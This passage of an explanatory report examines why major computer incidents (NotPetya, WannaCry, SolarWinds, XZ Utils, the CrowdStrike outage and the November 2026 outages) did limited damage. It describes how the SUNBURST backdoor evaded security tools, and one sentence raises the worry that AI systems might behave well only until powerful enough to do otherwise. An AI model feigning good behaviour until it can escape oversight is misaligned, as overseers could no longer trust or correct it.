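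Even the itemised losses are uncertain. The sales losses and costs in Merck's annual report add up to roughly $900 million, but Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion in its insurance case, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

The estimate for Ukraine has an even weaker basis. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces it to a remark by Ukraine's finance minister, who offered 0.5% of the country's economic output as the "boldest" assumption. Other writers repeated this upper limit as if it were a measurement. The paper suggests that the real loss might have been as low as $200 million. Even the upper limit, about $560 million, would be less than 6% of the $10 billion total, although Ukraine had three-quarters of the infections. Either most of the cost fell on a few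 large foreign companies, or the estimates missed much of what Ukrainians lost.

Johansmeyer estimated Russia's losses at about $245 million by taking the share of revenue that Maersk and Merck had lost and applying it to two large Russian victims, the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. Johansmeyer kept only 20% of the result, because both Russian companies had continued operating, and added an allowance for other victims. Johansmeyer admitted that the 20% was arbitrary, but even triple the estimate would be less than 0.05% of Russia's economic output, so the conclusion that the damage to Russia's economy was small does not depend on the exact figure.

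Johansmeyer used these estimates to argue that NotPetya was a "below-average cyber catastrophe". Some very costly worms from the early 2000s raise the average so much that most events fall below it, including some severe ones. Elsewhere, Johansmeyer called NotPetya the most significant cyber event since 2008.

Johansmeyer is right that the world economy absorbed the loss easily. Johansmeyer also claims that NotPetya points to a limit on the economic harm of cyberattacks. This is less convincing, because NotPetya's reach depended on who used a Ukrainian tax program. Knake warned that a similar attack through an equally common American program could be devastating.

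### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry, ransomware that also used EternalBlue, began spreading on 12 May 2017. It disrupted hospitals in Britain and organisations in many other countries. Before encrypting a computer's files, it tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and it stopped if it received an answer.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered it on the first day of the outbreak. Researchers often did this to count infected machines, and Hutchins did not know that it would also stop the worm. New copies then received an answer and shut themselves down, which was possible only because WannaCry's code included the check.

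Registering the address did not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted. At one hospital, staff viewed X-rays on portable machines and suspended some high-tech procedures, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries. They could still use a CT scanner that was not connected to the network, but its hard drive had limited space.

Nobody found a similar remote switch for NotPetya. Even if one had existed, someone would have had to find and use it within minutes to save most of Maersk's computers. Maersk had escaped WannaCry without Hutchins's help, because it had already installed Microsoft's patch.

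## Why did the SolarWinds intrusion break so little?

SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. The intruders then read files and email in government and company networks for months before anyone noticed. They left the computers working, mainly because they were spying and needed to stay hidden.

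### How the backdoor reached customers

The intruders entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review of the federal response. They added their own code to Orion inside the system that turns its source code into finished software. SolarWinds then signed the result. A digital signature shows that a file comes from its stated maker and that nobody has changed it since. The intruders had made their change before SolarWinds signed, so the signature was genuine and customers who checked it found nothing wrong.

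Like the attack through M.E.Doc, the SolarWinds intrusion was a supply-chain compromise. Orion was especially useful to an intruder because it monitored much of a customer's network and often stored passwords for other machines.

The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor, named it SUNBURST, and explained how it worked in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). SolarWinds signed the altered updates between March and May 2020. Once installed, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks. It then checked for security tools and held off if it found certain ones. Otherwise it looked up an internet address containing an encoded form of the victim's network name, so the intruders could tell whose network it was in. The reply could shut the backdoor down for good or send it to a second server, where the intruders could give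 it commands.

The intruders obtained real users' login details in the networks they chose. They routinely deleted the backdoor once they could log in like an ordinary employee.

### From 18,000 customers to about 100 victims

Anne Neuberger, the US deputy national security adviser for cyber, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) that roughly 18,000 organisations had downloaded the altered update. The intruders had gone further into nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies, or roughly one organisation for every 165 downloads.

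That ratio is approximate. Neuberger expected that investigators might find more victims, and the count had already grown since December, when Microsoft identified 40 among its own customers, according to GBH's *Microsoft Says 40 Customers Hit By Ongoing Hack Of Government Agencies* (2020). The intruders may also have reached some victims without using Orion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was investigating similar intrusions at places where it had found no affected copy of the program, according to its *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*. Even if the true number of victims was ten times higher, the intruders exploited only about 6% of the networks open to them.

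The intruders sent a backdoor to every customer who updated but used it on very few, so opposite descriptions of the intrusion both fit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it a "mass indiscriminate global assault", according to CRN's *Microsoft President Brad Smith*. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021) that the intruders showed "constraint and focus" and went after specific people and information.

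The intruders had at least two reasons to be selective about their victims. Every extra intrusion gave another security team a chance to notice them. Each one also took work, since they tailored their methods to the victim and often set up separate servers for it. Neither reason would have deterred an attacker who wanted to destroy data, because a wiper can work without staying hidden for long or having a person guide it through each network.

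### How FireEye found the intruders

In late November 2020, FireEye's staff investigated an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but this employee had not registered the second phone. More than 100 FireEye employees then worked almost around the clock to find out what the intruder had done.

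FireEye announced on 8 December that someone had broken into its network, but it did not yet know how. After exhausting nearly every other lead, its analysts took apart the Orion software line by line and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and the next day published instructions for detecting the backdoor.

By then almost nine months had passed since SolarWinds signed the first altered update, and nearly two years since the intruders entered its network. They hid by using servers in the same country as each victim and disguising the backdoor's messages as Orion's normal traffic. Neuberger added that they worked from inside the United States, where intelligence agencies can see little activity on private networks. According to Mandia, the victims did not know about the intrusion until the police or a business partner told them.

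If FireEye's staff had dismissed the alert, the spying could have gone on much longer. It also mattered that FireEye told others. Mandia said companies often keep quiet about intrusions because they fear lawsuits and a fall in their share price.

FireEye, Microsoft and GoDaddy, a company that registers internet addresses, then triggered the backdoor's own shutdown feature. As with WannaCry, they could do this only because the attackers had built in a way to stop their program. The shutdown made SUNBURST very hard to use, but it did not remove intruders who had already found other ways into a network.

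### How agencies removed the intruders

On 13 December, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion, and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* and its later supplements set out the rest of the repair. Agencies with the skills first copied the memory of affected machines as evidence. They then had to remove any accounts the intruders controlled before rebuilding the machines from trusted copies and replacing every password that Orion had used or stored.

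A new version of Orion was available, and the National Security Agency examined it and confirmed that the malicious code was gone. CISA also told agencies to label and isolate their backups of the altered versions, so that nobody would restore the backdoor by accident.

It is hard to say when the intruders were out. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021), an official said on 12 March that the agencies were in the third week of a four-week clean-up and that independent reviewers would finish checking the work by the end of the month. But on 22 April CISA issued further instructions to agencies where the intruders had been active and gave them until 16 July to complete the work, seven months after the discovery and almost sixteen months after the first altered update. In January 2022 GAO reported that CISA and some agencies were still responding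 to the intrusion.

### What nobody could repair

The intruders stole programs that FireEye's staff used to test customers' defences by imitating attackers. FireEye made the stolen tools less useful by releasing more than 500 countermeasures against them, and by February 2021 Mandia had seen no evidence that anyone had used the tools in an attack.

There is no such remedy for a stolen email. Neuberger said that the intruders had probably compromised any files or emails on the networks they entered. Unlike NotPetya's victims, SolarWinds' victims still had their data, but a foreign government also had it and could use it for years. The victims survived the intrusion but could only partly recover from it.

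The intruders also kept what they had learned about Orion. CISA warned that after such long access they were probably well placed to find other flaws in Orion's code that removing the backdoor would not fix. CISA let agencies resume using Orion only if they accepted the remaining risk.

The victims also could not be certain what had happened on their networks. An agency needed detailed activity records going back to the spring of 2020 to show that an intruder had done nothing more. GAO found that agencies had kept these records to varying degrees, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. In February 2021, Neuberger had still not ruled out that the intruders had deleted or altered data.

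The government learned from the intrusion that agencies should keep better records, but it was slow to act on this. Agencies had until August 2023 to reach an advanced standard of record-keeping. GAO found that only three of 23 had done so and rated 17 of the others "not effective", the lowest level.

### If the intruders had wanted to destroy data

SUNBURST could do more than steal data. FireEye found that it accepted commands to write and delete files, run other programs, disable services and restart the machine, so the intruders could have used it to deliver a wiper. Neuberger said the scale of the access was a concern because of its potential "to become disruptive". NotPetya, which also entered through a software company's updates, had already shown how much damage such an attack could do.

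A destructive attack through Orion would not have reached all 18,000 customers. Some had probably never installed the update, or had blocked Orion from contacting the internet. If only one in ten had been exposed, that would still be 1,800 organisations, within the range of estimates for NotPetya (600 to 7,000). They would also have differed from the businesses that used M.E.Doc. CyberScoop reported that recipients of the altered Orion update included the US departments of State, Homeland Security and Energy.

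Detection would probably not have prevented a destructive attack through the SolarWinds backdoor, since nobody had publicly identified it in almost nine months. The backdoor waited anywhere from a minute to 83 hours between contacts with its controllers, so an order to wipe everything would have reached different networks at different times, and the first victims might have warned the others to unplug Orion. But FireEye had taken about two weeks to trace its own intrusion to Orion, and careful attackers could have timed the damage to start everywhere at once.

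After that, the outcome would have depended on barriers inside each network, offline backups, and who was left to help. Maersk recovered from NotPetya with help from Microsoft and other companies that could still operate. In the SolarWinds intrusion, Microsoft had the altered software on its own systems, as CyberScoop reported, and so did FireEye. Both found and removed it, but a wiper might have disabled some of the companies that other victims would have called first. Society would very likely have survived, as it survived NotPetya, but recovery would have been slower and more expensive.

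The intruders had a strong reason not to wipe their victims' computers, because they would have had no new email to read. Attacking many customers at once would also have led investigators to Orion, and every other customer would have removed it, including those the intruders were still spying on. The intruders would have lost two years of work in a day. Fear of retaliation may also have held them back.

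This kind of protection depends entirely on what the intruder wants. In a war, the same government might decide that disabling an enemy's ministries was worth more than reading their email. Some people similarly worry that AI systems might behave well only until they are powerful enough to do otherwise. In Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020), Smith complained that the operation was reckless even as espionage, because it had created a serious vulnerability for the whole world.

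### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024 an engineer caught another supply-chain compromise before it had spread widely. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan, whose identity has not been publicly established, had spent more than two years making useful contributions to it and had earned the right to publish new versions. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines through the program administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was running unrelated speed tests when he noticed that these logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and posted a public warning on 29 March, about five weeks after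 the first altered release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and their developers quickly withdrew it. As with the Morris worm, a side effect of the code led to its discovery. If the backdoor had run faster, it might have reached a large share of the world's servers.

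## Why did the CrowdStrike outage end within days?

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start, and people had to repair them one at a time. Most were working again within a week because the crash had left their data intact and the repair was simple enough for many people to do at the same time.

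### What went wrong

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of an attack. Between new versions of the program, CrowdStrike sends out content updates, which are small files of patterns for Falcon to look for. These files contain data and no code, so CrowdStrike can react to a new kind of attack without changing the program.

As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, the February 2024 version of Falcon could detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. Each pattern for these attacks had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required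 a specific value in the 21st field. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed.

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons security companies put software there. It can see activity across the whole system, it starts early enough to catch malware that loads before other programs, and attackers find it harder to switch off. The disadvantage is that kernel code cannot fail and restart separately from the rest of the system. Windows could have closed an ordinary program and kept running, but when Falcon failed, Windows stopped the whole machine and showed a blue error screen.

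### Why testing missed the fault

CrowdStrike had tested the new feature, but all 12 of its automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. The feature also passed a stress test in March. Another program checked each content update for errors before release, but its check relied on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it approved the faulty file.

Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists this among the reasons the company trusted the fifth. But none of the earlier updates had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it. Running the new patterns in Falcon on a single Windows computer would probably have revealed the problem.

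CrowdStrike also sent the update to all customers at once. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Neither applied to content updates like this one.

### Why withdrawing the update was not enough

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 Universal Time on a Friday and withdrew it at 05:27. It affected only Windows machines that had a recent version of Falcon and were online between those times. It was just after midnight on the US East Coast, so office computers switched off for the night did not receive it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

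The withdrawal prevented new crashes but did little for machines that had already crashed. Falcon's kernel software loads early when Windows starts, so a restarted machine would often read the faulty file again and crash before it could download the corrected one. Some machines did download it in time, and CrowdStrike advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, because a wired machine gets online faster than one using Wi-Fi.

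For the rest, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire reported. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need its recovery key. Servers rented from cloud companies were easier to reach remotely. A technician could detach the crashed server's disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the file and put the disk back, or restore the server from a copy saved before 04:09.

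On 22 July CrowdStrike introduced automated methods that sped up recovery. By the evening of 24 July, the number of online Windows machines running Falcon was back to more than 97% of its level before the update, and by 29 July to about 99%. That was close to normal, since the number usually varies by about 1% from week to week. But these percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still down on 24 July was probably higher than 3%.

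### How much repair work there was

A rough calculation shows why days were enough:

working days = (machines × hours per repair) / (technicians × hours worked per day)

If each of the 8.5 million machines needed 15 minutes of someone's time, the repairs would take about 2.1 million hours of work. If 100,000 technicians each worked eight hours a day, they would finish in about 2.7 days.

Both the 15 minutes and the 100,000 technicians are assumptions. The actual recovery took almost six days to pass 97%, partly because technicians also had to find recovery keys and reach machines in other places. CrowdStrike published a video to help people working from home repair their own laptops. The calculation still gives roughly the right scale, and changing its assumptions shows what kept the outage short.

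If the CrowdStrike update had also destroyed data, technicians would have had to rebuild the affected machines, as Maersk did after NotPetya. At Maersk, about 12,000 people took ten days to install 49,000 servers and PCs, or roughly 2.4 days of one person's work per machine. At that rate, 100,000 technicians would have needed about 208 working days to rebuild 8.5 million machines. This estimate may be too high, because Maersk's figure includes restoring applications and not everyone worked all ten days. But even a quarter of it would be more than seven weeks, and any files without a backup would have been lost.

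Suppose the technicians' own computers had crashed too, leaving only 1,000 of the 100,000 technicians with a working one, and nobody could make repairs without one. If those 1,000 fixed their colleagues' computers first, the number of working technicians would double every 15 minutes, much as infections double when a worm spreads. All 100,000 would be at work after seven doublings, or an hour and three quarters.

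Losing 99% of the technicians' computers would therefore delay the recovery by less than two hours, provided the technicians could reach one another and the first 1,000 had the instructions and recovery keys. If a company kept its only copies of the keys on encrypted servers that had also crashed, its technicians could not use this method.

The outage could have lasted longer if the fault had kept returning. The 100,000 technicians could repair 3.2 million machines a day. If each machine crashed again a day after its repair, no more than about 3.2 million would ever be working at once, and the other 5.3 million would stay down. The technicians could clear the backlog only if repaired machines lasted more than 2.7 days on average. In 1988, staff at Purdue had a similar problem when the Morris worm returned to machines they had already patched. CrowdStrike's customers avoided this because the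 company had withdrawn the faulty file and nobody was trying to send it again.

### What the outage cost

*How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that airlines grounded planes, hospitals postponed or cancelled operations, and some 911 call centres were down for several hours. The outage also disrupted the ports of Rotterdam and Gdansk and took the British broadcaster Sky News off the air. Some people went back to older methods. London taxi drivers who could not take cards asked for cash, and some passengers paid extra for a detour to a cash machine.

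John Marcato, the technology chief of an IT company, told the magazine that an outage of this size "cost lives". That is plausible, given that emergency lines failed, but he cited no particular death or study. Trevor Horwitz, who runs a security consultancy, pointed out that hospitals could not update patients' records during the outage and that financial companies did not record some transactions. Backups cannot restore information that nobody recorded, so even this outage caused some permanent loss.

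The most widely quoted estimate of the outage's cost, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against computer outages. The estimate covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The worldwide cost was probably higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller companies, public services and almost every business based outside the United States.

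### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made Falcon check that a value exists before trying to read it. It now tests every new pattern, including tests without wildcards for each field. It also hired two outside companies to review Falcon's code.

Staged release is the change most likely to limit the damage from a different fault. CrowdStrike now sends a content update to a small group of machines first and watches for crashes and other problems before moving on to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates. If CrowdStrike had done this on 19 July, beginning with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down before it stopped the release, and 1,000 technicians could have repaired them in the same 2.7 days.

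Staged release means that the machines updated last wait longer for protection against new attacks. Marcato thought the delay was acceptable, since a company could still reach everyone in under a week. A week is a long time when an attack spreads in minutes, but a company sending out an update over a few hours could still pause after the first group.

To make repairs easier, Microsoft built Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a computer that cannot start download a fix. This could remove most of the hands-on work after a similar outage, but the feature is off by default in the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, the ones businesses use. In July 2026 Microsoft also released a tool that returns a Windows 11 computer to an earlier saved state. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Point-in-Time Restore for Windows 11* (2026), Microsoft planned to let administrators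 start the tool remotely.

Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. On 17 November 2026, more than two years after the outage, Microsoft released a platform that lets security programs monitor Windows and block threats without running their own code in the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight products that will use it, including Falcon in early 2027. Cimpanu (2026) noted in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* that the move is only partial. CrowdStrike's innovation chief, Alex Ionescu, described the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, so a fault there could still stop the whole machine.

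### The outages of November 2026

That release came at the end of a bad week for large computer systems. On 12 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft disrupted Outlook email, Teams and other workplace services. Within about an hour, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems.

The cause was a defect in a software change that Microsoft had begun rolling out in July. Microsoft (2026) reported that three ordinary conditions combined to trigger it: maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the email servers, and North America was at its busiest. When some servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important gateway had stopped responding, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026).

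Staged release would probably not have prevented this outage, because the change had already run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests, like CrowdStrike's, had missed the conditions that mattered. Its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processing cores.

A Microsoft 365 outage was easier to repair than the 2024 CrowdStrike outage because the fault was on Microsoft's own servers. Email was down for almost 24 hours, but no messages were lost and customers had nothing to fix on their own computers, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

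On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide because a newly installed router at a remote site had overwhelmed the agency's network. The stop lasted about five hours (CBS News, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026), but airlines needed longer to get their aircraft and crews back into place. Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026) put the total at nearly 20,000 cancelled flights. The FAA then stopped installing new routers.

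*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes other failures that followed. On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and a system failure at United Airlines held up departures. The next day an internal update interrupted Apple's App Store and music service, Marriott's customers had trouble signing in, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network used for classified information. JPMorgan resolved its problem and Apple's interruption was temporary, but the report does not give exact times for either.

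The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its own outage. These statements came from the organisations that had failed, within days of the events, but the causes they gave are specific and different, which makes a common cause less likely. Someone broke into an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but nobody has linked that attack to the outages.

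Many people suspected that hurried patching had caused the outages, because AI tools were finding security flaws faster than before and organisations were rushing to fix them. There is evidence for this in only one of the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA had been installing fixes after an October warning about PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that some systems did "not come back up". The NSA spoke of routine maintenance, which may have included those fixes. Microsoft's faulty change dated from July, so it could not have been a response to the PHP warning, and the FAA's trouble began with a router.

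Hurried patching could still cause more outages, because it leaves less time for testing and staged release. On the day of the NSA outage, American authorities urged organisations to install a fix for a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, which a security company had found with the help of AI. Trying such a fix on a few machines first makes it less likely to crash all of them, but leaves the others exposed for longer. That delay is also becoming more dangerous, as Google reported that month that attackers were using AI to work out which flaws new fixes repaired and attack machines that did not have the fixes yet.

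## Was the damage limited by structure or by luck?

Society survived the Morris worm, NotPetya, the SolarWinds intrusion and the CrowdStrike outage, but for different reasons. Some limits on the damage were designed, meaning that people had put them in place to reduce harm. Others were structural. They followed from how people had arranged their computers, businesses or aims, though nobody intended them as protection. Others were accidental and could easily have been missing. In the table, an attacker's choice is structural if the attacker's goal required it, and accidental if nothing prevented a worse choice.

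| Incident | Damage ceiling | Containment time | Repair capacity | Restorable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | The worm ran on only two kinds of machine (structural). Classified networks were separate (designed). The worm had no destructive code (accidental). | A bug overloaded machines and exposed the worm (accidental). | Experts knew one another (structural), and some happened to be in Berkeley (accidental). | Hardly tested, because the worm changed no files. |
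| NotPetya (2017) | It entered through a program used mainly in Ukraine (structural). | Nothing acted in time. | Companies that had escaped lent staff (structural). | Data on systems other than Windows survived (structural). A power cut saved one copy of Maersk's directory (accidental). |
| SolarWinds (2020) | The spies needed the computers to keep working (structural). | An alert about a second phone led to the intruders after almost nine months (designed). The backdoor had a shutdown feature (accidental). | Security companies could still work (structural). | Agencies could rebuild from trusted copies (designed). Nothing could make stolen email secret again. |
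| CrowdStrike (2024) | The crashes left stored data intact (structural). Many office computers were off for the night (accidental). | CrowdStrike could withdraw the file (designed). | Many people could do the short repair (structural). | Safe mode let people delete the faulty file (designed). |

Some of these labels are debatable. Morris may well have left out destructive code on purpose, but nothing about the Internet of 1988 would have stopped him from including it.

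Only one of the five designed limits, the separation of classified networks, reduced the maximum possible damage. The other four helped people detect a failure, stop it or repair it. How bad each incident could get depended mostly on what the attacker wanted, which software the victims used and what time it happened.

### Cross-checks, slow processes and clumsy attackers

Computers are tied to physical objects, laws and institutions, and an attacker who alters a computer record still has to get past those. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace an independent realm of "transactions, relationships, and thought itself" that did not need governments. Odlyzko pointed out that anyone who stole a password could do unlimited harm in such a realm. Electronic voting is one of Odlyzko's examples of how physical objects and institutions limit the harm. Every system in use had turned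 out to be suspect, so officials were moving towards machines that also produce a paper record they can audit. People have long tampered with paper ballots too, but election officials know how to keep that under control.

Criminals also make mistakes. To profit on a large scale, they usually need helpers, for example to launder the money, and a bigger organisation has more chances to slip up. Badly organised software can also hinder them. Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that attackers seldom get into such software without leaving traces, and often botch the code they add. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, spread beyond its facilities, and experts used its coding style and variable names to help link it to the United States and Israel.

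The table partly supports the idea of cross-checks. FireEye's alert was useful because a real employee could confirm that the second phone belonged to someone else. SolarWinds' customers also had a check, the digital signature on Orion, but it failed because it came from the company the intruders had already broken into. The phone calls and bank transfers around a faxed signature, by contrast, involve other people.

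There is less evidence that physical processes slowed the spread of these failures. NotPetya crossed Maersk's network in seven minutes, and CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of machines in 78 minutes. Physical processes did slow the harm that followed, which gave people time to respond. A container ship already at sea keeps sailing when the booking system fails, and its owner has days to find out what is on board.

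Attackers' mistakes are unreliable protection. The bug in Morris's worm exposed it but also caused most of the harm. No mistake by NotPetya's makers helped Maersk in time. The evidence is also biased, because investigators learn most about attackers who make mistakes and may never hear of those who don't.

Odlyzko made a broader argument in a 2019 essay, quoted at length in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019). For decades, simple tools could have made computers safer without a fundamental redesign. Most organisations did not use them, yet nothing terrible happened, so Odlyzko concluded that the threats were manageable. Another possibility is that the people able to do terrible damage did not want to.

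### What attackers want and fear

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, defended that explanation in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020). Lewis calls an event a catastrophe only if it causes casualties and destruction on a large scale. By that standard, no catastrophic cyberattack had occurred in the 25 years since people began predicting one.

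Lewis argues that few attackers have both the ability and a reason to cause a catastrophe. An attacker would have to hit a few central targets, such as a power grid, or many small ones at once, such as city water systems. Either would take planning, reconnaissance and special tools. Skilled criminals might manage it, but they would make almost no money from it. Russia and China are capable of damaging attacks, but they mainly want to spy and apply political pressure, and they try to keep the harm below the level that the United States would treat as a use of force. They also cannot be sure an attack would stay anonymous.

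A simple inequality captures the part about retaliation. An attacker holds back if

p × C > G

where p is the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the victim will identify the attacker and retaliate, C is the cost of the retaliation, and G is what the attacker gains. If retaliation would cost 100 times as much as the attack is worth, even a 2% chance of it is enough. Retaliation for spying is usually mild, which makes C small, so the same governments spy freely.

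The inequality also shows when deterrence fails. A government already at war may have little more to lose and much more to gain from an attack. Lewis expects Iran to use cyberattacks to cause major damage only once it has decided on a major armed conflict. Deterrence also fails against an attacker who feels certain of staying anonymous and so expects no punishment.

Lewis's account fits SolarWinds well, because the intruders were government spies who avoided visible damage, but it fits NotPetya badly. Lewis takes the absence of accidental escalation as a sign that advanced states closely control their cyber operations. But NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, also spread within Russia, so whoever released it either could not confine it or did not try to.

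Motives and deterrence do not explain the limited damage in the other two incidents either. Nobody has suggested that fear of retaliation restrained Morris, a graduate student whose worm did more than he intended. The CrowdStrike outage had no attacker. Odlyzko observed in the 2019 essay that most prominent computer disasters came from ordinary programming bugs or operators' mistakes, which threats cannot deter.

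Lewis also argues that modern economies are hard to damage because people quickly repair them. After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that bombing had hardened resistance and that people had restored production, although pre-war planners had expected bombing to break both civilian morale and industrial production. This explanation fits the table better, since people could still make repairs in every incident. It also does not depend on who caused the damage. But somebody outside the damaged area has to be able to help, as Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte were when NotPetya hit Maersk.

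### How much people can undo

Another explanation is that cyberattacks do little permanent damage. In *What everyone misses when it comes to cyber attacks* (2023), Johansmeyer places attacks on a scale from permanent to reversible, with nuclear attacks at the permanent end and cyberattacks close to the reversible end. Artillery damage to buildings can take years to repair, and in the Bosnian cities of Sarajevo and Mostar even small-arms damage has lasted. Ransomware stopped Colonial Pipeline, the largest oil pipeline in the United States, for five days in 2021. By contrast, wind farms physically damaged in the war in Ukraine had been affected for months when Johansmeyer wrote.

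Software is easier to restore than a wind turbine because, unlike a turbine, it can be copied at almost no cost. Once Maersk had a clean version of its standard software, it could install that version on 45,000 PCs.

The comparison with Ukraine is uneven, however, because an army was trying to destroy things there, while a ransomware gang wants payment and needs its victims to believe that they can get their files back. Ransomware damage is therefore reversible partly because of the attacker's business model. NotPetya only posed as ransomware, and its victims could not recover their files by paying.

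Damage to software is also easier to reverse than the damage software causes. An engineer can reinstall the program that controls a centrifuge, but that won't repair a centrifuge the program has wrecked. Even restoring software requires a good copy, so reversibility depends on the restorable state and is not a separate protection.

Johansmeyer's practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. If people can undo much of the damage from a cyberattack, funding faster recovery deserves as much attention as deterrence and prevention.

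### Shared software and copies that fail together

Dan Geer, a computer security specialist, is much less reassured by the record. In *A Rubicon* (2018), he starts from the idea that risk comes from dependence. If a shop depends on a payment company that depends on a particular database program, the shop also depends on that program, probably without knowing it. Thousands of businesses may share this hidden dependence and fail on the same day. Geer calls this unacknowledged correlated risk. It makes losses heavy-tailed, with most days getting better but a few worse than any before.

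Redundancy, or keeping spare copies, is the usual defence against breakdowns. A short formula shows when it works:

chance that all copies fail = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

Here n is the number of copies, p is the chance that each copy fails independently of the others, and q is the chance of a single event that disables them all. If p is 10% and q is zero, three copies reduce the chance of losing everything to 0.1%, and six reduce it to one in a million. If q is 2%, the chance with three copies is about 2.1%, and adding more copies can't bring it below 2%.

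When parts wear out at random, the copies rarely all fail together. But an intelligent opponent looks for a weakness that all the copies share. Maersk lost almost all of its 150 or so directory servers to such a common-mode failure, and another 150 of the same kind would not have helped.

Geer argues that redundancy can even add to the risk. Suppose an intruder wants to steal the directory instead of destroying it, and has a 1% chance of getting into each server, independently of the others. With 150 servers, the chance of getting into at least one is about 78%.

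NotPetya supports Geer's argument, but the CrowdStrike outage shows that the problem is wider than Geer suggests. Geer contrasts intelligent opponents with random faults, which redundancy can handle. CrowdStrike's mistake was unintended, but the failures it caused were not random, because identical copies share accidental faults as well as weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. A company with two identical Windows servers running Falcon could have lost both within minutes.

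Security software is especially likely to cause this kind of failure. The lecture *Uncertainty in security* (2025) notes that Falcon has to run on many systems, with extensive access to each, to protect them. It also traces a failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, to a system meant to protect computers.

Geer recommends diversity, which means having more than one way of doing a job so that no single fault stops them all. The table contains some evidence that this works. Maersk's Linux machines and mainframes survived because NotPetya attacked Windows. Less than 1% of the world's Windows machines crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, largely because most did not run Falcon. In slides from a talk, Odlyzko also recommends diversity and dividing systems into compartments.

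Diverse systems are harder to maintain because each kind needs its own patches and experts. In 1988 Los Alamos had no Unix expert on site when the worm arrived. Geer accepts that diverse systems are less efficient but considers the resilience well worth it. Companies that compete on cost often decide otherwise, and a common-mode failure also disrupts people who had no say in that decision.

### Security as "the absence of unmitigatable surprise"

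Geer defines security as "the absence of unmitigatable surprise". Surprises will always happen, so security depends on whether people can limit the harm from each one. By this definition, an organisation that has frequent break-ins but can always contain them is more secure than one that has never had a break-in but could not survive one.

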